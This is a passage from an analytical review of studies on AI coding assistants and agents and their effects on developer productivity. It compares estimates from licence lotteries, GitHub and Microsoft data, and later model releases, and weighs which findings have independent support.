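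Workers who won a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those who didn't. That average includes winners who hardly used the tool. For people whom the licence turned into regular users, meaning that they used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours. The second figure is the first divided by the increase in regular use:

1.3 ÷ 0.36 = 3.6

The lottery therefore raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. The division assumes that a licence has no effect on people who don't become regular users. That assumption would be harder to defend for coding agents, because one engineer's agent can create review work for another.

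Dillon and colleagues found no change in the time people spent in meetings. Workers changed habits they could change alone, such as how they handled email, but not those that required colleagues to change too. A developer can likewise write code alone but needs colleagues to review it, although this is only an analogy.

Use also varied widely between the firms in the trial, all of which had volunteered to try the product early. At the firm with the lowest use, workers with a licence used Copilot in an average of 6.3% of weeks, compared with 75% at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm explained 26% of the variation in use between workers, while industry alone explained less than 5%.

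Coding agents show a similar pattern. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) covers 25,264 pull requests by agents in 2,361 projects over three months. The average was about 11 per project, but the median was one or two, so a small number of projects accounted for most of the agents' pull requests.

If use varies as much among Jellyfish's customers, Chen and Stratton's average effect is a poor prediction for any one firm. An agent that makes its users write 60% more code would raise a firm's output by less than 4% if 6% of its engineers used it, and by 45% if 75% did.

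One way to check Chen and Stratton's estimates would be to randomly choose when whole firms, or separate product teams, get access to an agent, and then count resolved issues. A lottery among workers within a firm couldn't replace the study's design, because teammates with and without access produce the finished software together.

### Which results have independent support

The finding that agents increase the amount of code has the best support. The GitHub and Microsoft studies used different data and comparison groups, and both found sizeable gains that lasted for months. The size of the gain is much less certain because it depends on whose output the researchers count and how they average it.

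Some evidence suggests that newer agents explain part of the increase between the August and November versions. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The effect on their commits was stable through the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November. Because the group stayed the same, wider adoption can't explain the rise. Microsoft's results don't show a similar increase in early 2026. The estimated gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

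The broader claim that finished software grows less than code also has independent support, but only from the GitHub study. The Microsoft study measures output only up to merged pull requests, and the other two don't measure finished software.

The estimates of how much more finished work companies produce, about 4% in August and 13.7% in November, come only from the Harvard data. Releases on public GitHub projects are a poor substitute, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang note that their data exclude software that firms build for internal use or sell to other businesses. For assistants, Chen and Stratton found essentially no gain in resolved issues, while autocomplete users on GitHub made 10% more releases (95% interval about 2% to 18%).

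The measurements behind the review explanation have little outside support either. Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the shrinking gains to human work at later stages, but they don't measure how long reviews take. The LeadDev survey supports Chen and Stratton's account, but it records opinions. Awan found that reviews on open-source projects became faster, with or without agents, but volunteers reviewing public code may behave differently from employees. Microsoft could check the explanation by comparing how many pull requests its engineers submitted with how many they merged, and by measuring how long each one waited.
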